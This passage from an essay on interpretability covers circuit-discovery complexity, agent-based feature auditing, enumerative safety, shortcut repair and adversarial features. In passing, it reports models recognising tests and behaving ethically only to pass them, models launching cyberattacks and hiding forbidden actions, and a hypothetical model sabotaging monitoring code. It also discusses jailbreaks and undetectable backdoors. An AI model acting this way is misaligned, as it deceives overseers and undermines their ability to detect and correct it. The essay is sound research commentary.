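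*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its agent writes a description, tests it on texts that should and shouldn't activate the latent, and revises it up to four times. A revised description ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each first draft competed against up to four revisions, and with four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time, so these percentages are weak evidence of improvement. Individual cases are more convincing. The agent first described one latent as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology, then correctly identified it in revision as responding to informal French.

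### Problems that are hard for any computer

Some questions about networks are hard to answer even for a computer that makes no errors in interpreting snippets. Several of the exact results concern multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest common type of network, in which each neuron takes input only from the previous layer. Language models contain multi-layer perceptrons as components.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons. One of their problems is this: given a perceptron *M*, an input *x* and a number *u*, find a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output on its own,

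*C(x) = M(x), with |C| ≤ u*

or report that there is none. Such a circuit would show which neurons are enough to produce a suspicious answer. A perceptron with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ circuits of exactly ten neurons, so trying them all is out of the question.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

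If the circuit must match the network on every input, the problem is complete for a higher class, Σ₂ᵖ. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because the checker has to confirm that the two agree on every input. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | For one known input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most *u* neurons that are enough for the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
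| Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Decide whether removing any *k* neurons from a chosen group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that is enough for the output, and one neuron it can't lose | Polynomial time | Unknown |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as everything in NP, and the "co" classes are the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Finding a sufficient circuit stays hard for shallow networks, for networks with few inputs and for small circuits, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP. No polynomial-time method can guarantee even an approximate answer, meaning a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. One task useful to an auditor can be done in polynomial time, but someone has to supply a concept first. Given one set of inputs that contain the concept and another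 set that don't, a computer can find the neurons that respond to all of the first set and none of the second.

A related problem concerns the input rather than the neurons. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that settles the answer whatever the rest of the input contains. For the hip-fracture classifier, it might be a patch of pixels that produces "fracture" no matter what the other pixels show. A patch in a corner, away from the bone, would expose the fault at once. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared perceptrons with simpler models on problems of this kind, and Bassan, Amir and Katz later extended the comparison to explanations that cover all inputs. Deciding whether a perceptron's answer has a sufficient reason of a given size *k* is NP-hard and lies within Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues proved that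 it stays NP-hard even for a network with only one hidden layer between input and output.

Network verification is the problem of determining whether any input in a specified region produces a specified bad output. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units when linear inequalities define the region and the bad output. A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass their input on, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can settle the question quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and in the worst case a verifier may have to check an enormous number of them.

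Verification covers infinitely many inputs at once, which testing cannot do. But to use it for debugging, someone must write down both the region of inputs and the bad output. It is easy to write inequalities that describe "every picture within this distance of that photograph" but hard to write them for "every picture that contains a fork."

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that in some kinds of network a dishonest developer can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

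### Why hardness proofs don't settle the matter

If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every case of it unless P = NP. The proof typically works by constructing networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training on photographs or text may never produce such networks. SAT solvers routinely handle many large instances of another NP-complete problem, Boolean satisfiability, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some of the circuit problems into that form.

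The proofs also concern ideal answers, such as the smallest possible circuit, but someone looking for a watermark detector can tolerate a few unnecessary neurons. The polynomial-time task in the table's last row drops the requirement that the circuit be the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why a popular heuristic, which removes one component at a time and keeps the change if the output barely moves, often finds something interesting. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of locations it examines. The method doesn't promise the smallest circuit, so it doesn't contradict the hardness results.

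Exact guarantees are sometimes possible in practice. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to check whether a network and a candidate circuit, given the same input, could produce outputs that differed by more than a set amount anywhere in a small region around a photograph. They obtained circuits that provably match the network to within that amount throughout such regions, while tiny changes to the input broke the circuits that ordinary sampling had found. But their networks were standard vision models from verification research, much smaller than a leading language model.

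Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes the ideal problems manageable, but they think the evidence so far points the other way, since current heuristics often disagree with each other and return circuits that don't match the network. Even a problem that can be solved in polynomial time may be unaffordable. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of features, yet testing every pair was unaffordable at every price in the cost table. Complexity theory gives good reason not to expect a general method that always returns the ideal explanation, but it doesn't show that a search of any particular network must fail.

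### AI agents as the workforce

The obvious reply to the scale argument is that agents can now do the searching instead of people. At one minute per latent, 10,000 agents working in parallel would examine 34 million latents in 57 hours. Agents can also decide what to look for, which makes them more useful than a fast labeller. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that a perfect description has little value if nobody knows which of thousands of latents to inspect.

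*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes the most complete attempt so far, a program that looks for spurious features in text classifiers without human labels for those features. A language model reads training examples, with the right answers hidden, and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for the word "never". The program keeps patterns that predict an answer in one part of the data and again in another. To test whether the classifier depends on a pattern, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

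Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The program selected ten patterns, and the editing test confirmed that BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, yet neither model depended on it. The editing test therefore ruled out a pattern that the data alone would have suggested, and the program did this checking at a scale that a person would find tedious.

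Most of the confirmed patterns were already known, such as treating sentences that share many words as if one implied the other. The program found these without being given them, which is evidence that it works, but this doesn't show how many unknown faults it would find. A second test gives a rough idea of what it misses. It used a dataset of online comments that lists eight groups of people whose mention predicts that a comment is toxic. The program found patterns for six of them and missed "male" and "female". Retraining part of BERT with the help of these patterns still raised accuracy on the group of comments it classified worst from 59% to 72%, slightly better than the 70% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-written labels.

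Restricting the program to lines of code keeps it rigorous but also limits it, because a writer's style or a shift of topic won't fit into a simple true-or-false test. When several patterns occur in the same text, the editor removes them together by default, so the measured effect may come from the combination.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search inside the network instead. They train a relative of the SAE on an image classifier, with a dictionary of 6,144 features, and calculate from its weights how strongly each feature feeds into others. They flag features that feed strongly into a class but are rarely active in a broad collection of pictures of that class. This method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird".

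These are two of the faults that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found, and Chen and colleagues report no others, so there is little evidence that the method finds new faults. The rule for flagging a feature can also miss faults. If nearly every available picture of a horse carried a watermark, the watermark would be active as often as the horse, and the method would class it as a legitimate cause.

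The method does make it practical to calculate the connection between every pair of features, though. Each calculation only requires multiplying two lists of numbers. If each list has 5,000 entries, all 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs in a dictionary of 34 million would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a processor that performs 10¹⁵ a second would finish in under two hours. Agents could then concentrate on the strongest connections. Chen and colleagues found that the raw weights alone are a poor guide, and that it helps to account for how often two features are active together. When they disabled the ten features that this combined measure ranked highest for each class, one model's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, compared with 48% when they used the raw weights. But a strong connection only shows that one feature feeds another, so it doesn't reveal a joint effect like the bank's, where two features matter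 only in combination.

### Who checks the agents

If agents describe 34 million latents, people can read only a sample. Suppose they check 300 random descriptions and find no errors. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. Even then, up to 340,000 descriptions could be wrong, including those of the dangerous latents. Sampling can estimate the overall error rate, but it is unlikely to find a particular mistake.

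Other agents can check every description, but they help only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each overlook 10% of errors independently, together they overlook 1%. If both overlook the same errors, they still overlook 10%. Models trained on similar text may well overlook similar errors. As a precaution, Ravuru and Srivastava sensibly used models from two companies, one to edit the texts and the other to check the edits. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed the check, 94 had kept the right answer.

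Scores from language models are a weaker safeguard, as the "so far" example showed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions from the original GPT-4 project by checking whether each neuron responded to all the texts that fit its description and to no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

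A better approach is to make agents state their findings in a form that leaves less room for interpretation. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free prose with a structured language for describing features, and its descriptions were as accurate as prose but shorter and more consistent. The lines of code in UNMASK go further, because a computer can run them on any text and an experiment on the classifier can prove them wrong, so nobody has to trust the agent that proposed a dependence.

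This works for faults that an agent reports, since each report comes with a test, but there is no test to run when an agent reports nothing. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first part of their program to a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. For one category, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter, and they say they can't tell whether the category has no superficial patterns or only ones that the program can't express.

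## Whether safety needs a complete list

How much an incomplete list of features matters depends on what the list is for. A hospital that wants a better fracture classifier can repair the faults it has found and use the improved version. A company that wants to promise its model will never deceive a user must also rule out deception caused by features it hasn't found, because a single exception would make the promise false.

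### Enumerative safety

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could go through the list and show that it contained nothing dangerous. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues restated this hope, called enumerative safety, in a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.

The idea is attractive because of the logical form of a safety claim, which *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out. Let *Viol(P, x, s)* mean that program *P*, run on input *x* for *s* steps, has done something forbidden. Anyone can check a single case by running the program. Then

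*P is unsafe if Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and some s*

*P is safe if Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and every s*

A program can pass any number of test runs and still be unsafe, because a single untested input could make it fail. Enumerative safety means checking every feature of the network instead of every input. Even a billion features would be far fewer than the possible inputs.

The replacement needs four premises:

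1. The list contains every feature that the model uses.
2. Whoever reads the list can recognize a dangerous feature.
3. The model cannot behave dangerously without using a dangerous feature.
4. The list contains no dangerous features.

The missing London boroughs and the unreliable descriptions of latents cast doubt on the first two. The third fails if harmless features can be dangerous in combination, like the postcode and the phone in the bank example.

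The fourth is probably false for any capable language model. A model needs some way to represent deception just to summarize a spy novel. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code, and showed that they influence the model's outputs. They did not think the mere existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and thought it more important to study when the features activate and which circuits they belong to. Elhage and colleagues had expected this problem, and suggested that a more useful claim might be that features for deception play no part in certain circuits. But to support that claim, researchers would need to know how the features connect as well as what they are, and combinations take far more work to check than single features.

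So a complete list would not be sufficient for safety, and it isn't always necessary, because people can sometimes prove a claim about every case without examining the cases. A classifier that can only output "fracture" or "no fracture" cannot insult a patient, whatever features it uses. If a payment system rejects every transfer above $1,000, an AI agent that can only pay through that system can't make a larger one. These guarantees come from restricting what the network can do, so nobody has to understand its features. They work well when people can state the harm as a simple rule. No such rule separates deceptive sentences from honest ones, so a company that lets a model write freely can't get the same guarantee against deception.

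### Repairing some shortcuts and leaving others

Developers who give up on a complete list can still repair the worst faults they find, but repairing one fault can make another worse. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reported this effect in image classifiers. In UrbanCars, one of the paper's datasets, the network is supposed to recognize a car's body type, but the background and a second object in the picture also tend to predict the answer, so the network can use them as shortcuts. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. The paper also proposed a method, Last Layer Ensemble, that reduced reliance on several shortcuts without this effect.

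Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reproduced the effect and offers an explanation. In a simplified linear model, each feature votes for or against the right answer:

*margin = core + (shortcuts that favor the right answer) − (shortcuts that favor the wrong one)*

The core is the feature the network should use, and each term is the strength of that feature's influence on the network's answer. The network is right when the margin is above zero. Repairing a shortcut means retraining the network on pictures edited so that the shortcut no longer predicts anything, which removes its influence.

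Suppose a network identifies birds, and the bird has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. These numbers are invented, but the margins follow from the formula.

| Shortcuts that favor the wrong answer | No repair | Watermark repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Watermark only | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Background only | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | 1 |

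Repairing the network's dependence on the watermark makes it misclassify pictures in which only the background is misleading. It had classified them correctly because the watermark and the bird together outweighed the background. The repair does not increase the background's weight relative to the bird, so a lower score on these pictures does not prove that the network has come to rely more on the background.

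The worst case improves, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model further repairs never make the worst case worse. Repairing the background alone is enough to get every row right, even though the network still uses the watermark. In general, a developer can stop once

*core > total strength of the remaining shortcuts*

Alavi tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, some with a watermark. Correcting the model's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, to 85.8% with the watermark correction, and to 98.2% with both.

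The losses can be much larger. In another test, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and repaired four of the shortcuts. Accuracy fell by 42 points on average on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. A developer who looked only at the worst case would miss this drop, and the repair would leave people who send in such pictures worse off.

Partial repairs are also more sensitive to errors in the edited pictures. An automatic tool usually makes these pictures, and it sometimes changes the bird by mistake while leaving the old label in place. With only the background repaired, the worst group's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when Alavi introduced this error into 5% of the edited pictures. The network tolerated more errors when both shortcuts had been edited, because it had no shortcut left to use when the bird predicted the label less reliably.

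Alavi also derives a certificate, an upper limit on the repaired network's error rate when someone changes the listed shortcuts. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, it is

*error after edits ≤ ordinary error + (share of edits that change the prediction) / (1 − share of edits that are faulty)*

with the last term taken from whichever type of edit makes it largest. The limit held in all 20 tests on the bird photographs, although it was loose, at 8–9% when the measured figure was under 2%. It applies to any kind of network and doesn't require anyone to understand the network's features. But it only covers the types of edit on the list, one at a time. Alavi points out that no method based on observed data alone could extend it to every shortcut, because two different causal structures can produce identical training data and disagree about which feature will remain reliable.

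### Whether the remainder is harmless

The stopping rule seems to make a complete list unnecessary. If developers rank shortcuts by strength and repair the strongest first, the rest should eventually be too weak to matter.

However, the rule depends on the total strength of the remaining shortcuts. A hundred shortcuts with a strength of 0.05 each add up to 5, which is more than a core of 3. In ordinary use, some would push toward the right answer and others toward the wrong one, so they would mostly cancel out. But if a hospital bought new scanners and reorganized its departments in the same month, many of the shortcuts could become misleading at once. Nobody can add up the strengths of shortcuts that haven't been found.

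Finding shortcuts in order of strength can also be hard. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the others outweighed it. A search that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs. Alavi's method, which instead measures how much the network's score changes, found all eight. But it relied on a list of candidate edits, which an auditor of an ordinary network lacks.

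Rare triggers are the hardest case for any ranking by average effect. Suppose that one feature is present in a tenth of inputs and moves the output by 0.01, while another is present in one input in a billion and moves the output by 10. Their average effects are

*0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001*

*0.000000001 × 10 = 0.00000001*

The rare feature ranks 100,000 times lower, although its effect when present is 1,000 times larger. Ranking features by their largest effect would put it near the top, but only after someone found an input that contains it or activated it artificially.

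Some researchers have started looking for features that are inactive on the test inputs. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a method that narrows tens of thousands of inactive features down to 50 candidates that might affect a model's safety. Interventions confirmed 47 of the 50 on Gemma 2 2B and 42 of 50 on Qwen3-8B, both open models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, tended to suppress the features that the method ranked highest. A list of the most active features would not reveal the problem in those cases, because it comes from a feature that fails to activate.

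The method selected candidates for their likely effect on safety, so those success rates do not show that most inactive features are important. It also started from a known concern, whether the model refuses harmful requests, so the tens of thousands of features it discarded could include a trigger for some behaviour that nobody had thought to measure. Still, the result is good evidence against assuming that a feature is harmless because it was inactive during testing.

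Whether some features can be left unexamined depends on the harm they could do. A hospital has many more urgent problems than a rare feature that makes a classifier misread one radiograph in a billion. But if a rare feature could make an AI agent give an attacker control of a power station, its rarity is little protection, because the attacker can supply the trigger deliberately. Fixing the worst faults first makes sense when harms are limited and inputs arrive by chance. The case for a complete search is strongest when a single failure would be catastrophic or when someone is looking for one to exploit.

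### What partial inspection finds in released models

Companies already inspect models' internals without anything close to a complete list of features. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

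Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference between the two prompts' activations from the model's activations during the tests, which made the model less likely to treat them as tests. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

This finding was valuable because the company would otherwise have had a misleading safety result, and it required only one direction in the model's activations. But the team already suspected that the model could recognize tests. Subtracting the direction removed only part of the effect, so misalignment could exceed 8%. The 8% figure may also partly reflect side effects of the intervention, and Nanda and colleagues describe ruling these out as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

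Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says this fits a wider pattern in which simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But when they don't know why a model behaves as it does, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations they hadn't expected. The AuditBench results are less encouraging about that second use, since sparse autoencoders gave little benefit there.

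Partial inspection can also help explain bad behaviour that has already happened. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be confused or undermining the monitoring, and people are unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous account of which it was. Investigators can look for the cause of that act without listing everything else the model might do, but only after someone has noticed the act.

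### What research teams say about complete understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bets strongly that interpretability will reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and sets a goal for Anthropic that it can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

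Most of this falls short of enumerative safety, because Amodei refers to "most model problems" rather than all of them and argues that every advance helps. But he also suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically, which is a more demanding goal because it covers every input.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability research has the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour briefly enough for a person to hold the explanation in mind. Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only the main features, but this leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

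This last point applies directly to a search that stops after the largest effects. The point about length is less relevant to enumerative safety, because no one has to hold the whole list in mind if agents can search it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the practical returns "roughly nonexistent", and cite a series of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Anthropic's later audit of Sonnet 4.5 is only a partial counterexample, because it worked by changing a broad pattern of activations, which is close to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and did not depend on reverse-engineering the model.

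Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but he argued against that view in 2025. Researchers can find evidence that a model is deceptive, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure, and nobody has a correct answer to check an explanation against. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports the conclusion that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

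Nanda proposes combining several imperfect checks that fail in different ways, rather than stopping the research, because tests that only observe a model's behaviour also have serious weaknesses. If one check misses 10% of dangerous acts and another independently misses 20%, together they miss 2%. Combining checks can therefore catch more dangerous acts without a complete list of features, but the calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same acts. Nanda makes an exception for a future in which AI systems do large amounts of safety research, which might include inspecting every latent in detail, and says the effects of this are too hard to predict.

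In December 2025 Nanda's team explained why it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team's post says that its members were "disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", including their own. They give several technical reasons:

- Sparse autoencoders leave an error that "shows no signs of going away".
- Networks often compensate when an experimenter disables a part, so the experiment does not show clearly what the part was doing.
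- Modern models act over many steps and call other programs, which makes the process that needs explaining much more complicated.
- Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

They now choose practical tasks, such as discovering a model's hidden goal, and judge methods by how well they perform on them. They say that they "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment", and describe full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". A commenter on the post objected that this approach steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Chris Potts of Stanford also favors methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. But Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views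 of interpretability research* that even informal attempts to work out what a model is doing count as interpretability, which makes it hard to call the field useless.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

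Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work", Lindsey writes, because Anthropic must explain real incidents, including some in which models aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Models are also doing more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read a model's activations directly.

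A monitor that runs while people use a model only has to check the inputs the model receives, so it could catch a one-in-a-billion trigger when someone sends it. Developers would need to know in advance what the resulting misbehaviour looks like in the activations, but not what triggers it. The monitor would also have to stop the misbehaviour in time.

Neither team's change of direction proves that complete understanding is impossible. Both teams give reasons such as the goal being slow, expensive or less pressing than another. Google DeepMind's technical reasons are evidence against the methods of 2025, especially sparse autoencoders. Cammarata draws nearly the opposite lesson from the trouble with those methods. He thinks researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments at scale. He also thinks the outlook for understanding networks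 may be far better than he had feared.

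## Features that people cannot perceive or name

Watermarks, bird feeders and postcodes are easy to understand once someone points them out. The comprehension argument concerns features that would stay puzzling even then, and its first premise is that trained networks use them. Image classifiers provide strong evidence for this premise. Most of that evidence concerns patterns too faint to see, but people might fail to understand a feature for other reasons too.

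### Four kinds of incomprehensible feature

- A feature can be too faint to perceive. A pattern that changes each pixel's brightness by one part in a hundred can be perfectly regular and still invisible.
- A feature can be visible but unnamed. Many people can recognize a friend's walk from across the street without being able to say what is distinctive about it.
- A feature can be too complex to hold in mind. A rule might add up 500 weak clues, each of which is easy to understand alone.
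- A feature can depend on a concept that people lack. A doctor in 1800 could have described every line on a modern antibody test without learning anything about the patient, because nobody yet had the concept of an antibody.

People can amplify a faint pattern or name an unnamed one, but neither step would shorten a rule with 500 parts or give people a concept they lack.

### Patterns that a tiny change can reverse

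The best evidence for faint features comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network get them wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts a well-known case in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change that people could not detect. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many such errors come from real patterns in the data, whereas researchers had mostly treated them as flaws in the network.

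Their definitions are for a task with two classes, where the right answer *y* is +1 or −1. A feature *f* gives a number for each input *x*, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right answer:

*average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero*

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an opponent has made the most damaging change *δ* from a set of allowed changes:

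*average of [the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero*

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with *ρ* clearly above zero, but fails the second even for *γ* = 0. It predicts the right answer in ordinary data, but an opponent can make it predict the wrong one.

These definitions do not mention human perception, but researchers usually allow only changes that people can't notice. If such a change reverses a feature, people probably weren't seeing that feature.

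An invented example shows how a pattern can be both faint and reliable. Suppose that grey pictures of cats and dogs are 100 pixels on a side, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A fixed, random-looking pattern marks each pixel plus or minus. In cat pictures the plus pixels are 0.01 brighter than average and the minus pixels 0.01 darker, and in dog pictures it is the other way round. Other differences between pictures change each pixel independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the pattern is lost in the noise at any one pixel. But a network can add the plus pixels, subtract the minus pixels and divide by 10,000. The result is 0.01 for a cat and −0.01 for a dog, with a standard deviation of only

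*0.2 / √10,000 = 0.002*

Each class is then five standard deviations from zero, so the network would make less than one error in a million. But changing every pixel by just over 0.02 could make it classify any cat as a dog.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) built a feature like this from real photographs of trucks and frogs by combining many individually weak and fragile patterns.

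### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether networks really learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the visible content of each picture was no help in predicting its label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph *x*, they chose a target class *t*.
3. They adjusted the pixels slightly to make the network put the photograph in class *t*. Writing *L* for the network's loss, they looked for the picture *x′* that minimizes *L(x′, t)* while staying within a small distance *ε* of *x*.
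4. They stored the altered picture with the label *t*. A person would see an ordinary photograph of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on the original test photographs, with nothing altered and the right labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. On CIFAR-10 the distance limit was 0.5, which would change each colour value by about 2 steps on a scale of 255 if it were spread evenly over a picture.

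The target classes were random in one version and depended on the original class in the other, where every dog, for example, became a "frog".

| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Systematic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The systematic version has the lowest accuracy but gives the strongest evidence. Everything a person can see in its training set predicts the wrong answer. Dogs are labeled "frog", for example, so a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test set a frog, and would score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. It could only do so by learning the faint changes that had made the first network answer "frog", which are also good evidence of real frogs.

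Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks with five different designs on the systematically relabelled pictures. The designs that scored best on the normal test were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the first network. This suggests that different networks learn many of the same faint features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

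### Challenges to the experiment

One worry is that the altered pictures might contain weak traces of visible features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but the pixel adjustments may push each picture's value by 0.1 towards its new label. This creates a small correlation that a network could learn from. With systematic labels the push doesn't help, because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, which indicates a cat.

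Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for leakage of visible information by training a simple classifier on ten provably robust features. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some visible information had leaked in. With systematic labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result in the table. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may explain more of the random-label result than Goh's comparison implies, though it does not explain the systematic-label result.

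Goh points out a flaw in the formal definition of non-robust features. If a useful, robust feature such as "blue sky" is combined with a fragile pattern that predicts nothing, the mixture can count as useful and non-robust, even though only the sky is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such mixtures cannot explain their experimental result. The pixel adjustments would reverse only the fragile pattern, so the new network would learn to associate blue sky with the wrong class and would fail on the normal test.

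Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature at all. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks for the same task as the target network and looked for a picture *x′* that minimizes

*L(x′, t) for the target network + average of L(x′, y) over the ten others*

Such a picture fools the target network while the other networks still give the right answer, *y*. These pictures fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, while pictures made in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the systematic relabelling with these pictures, the network trained on them got 2.5% accuracy on the normal test, compared with 23.7% using the usual method.

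Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, after giving 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. A simple rule could have told them apart even if the pictures were changed by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Once the network had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed nearly all its answers. An invisible change can therefore make a network answer wrongly even if the network hasn't learned a real pattern that people can't see.

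Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. The quirks also matter for debugging because the target network depends on them, though there may be no fact about cats or frogs that explains why.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common the two types are. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and ran each successful adversarial example through four other networks that differed from it only in their random starting values. They then scored how much the attack changed the other networks' outputs. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of about 1 means a change as large as the difference between the outputs for two ordinary pictures of the classes concerned. A low score means that the attack exploited a quirk of one network.

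| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Adversarial examples scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks therefore often exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones almost always change something that other networks also use. Attacks that rely on quirks are also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to their altered pictures, those made in the usual way kept their false label 95% of the time, but those designed to fool only one network went back to their true label 86% of the time.

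### Useful for one kind of training

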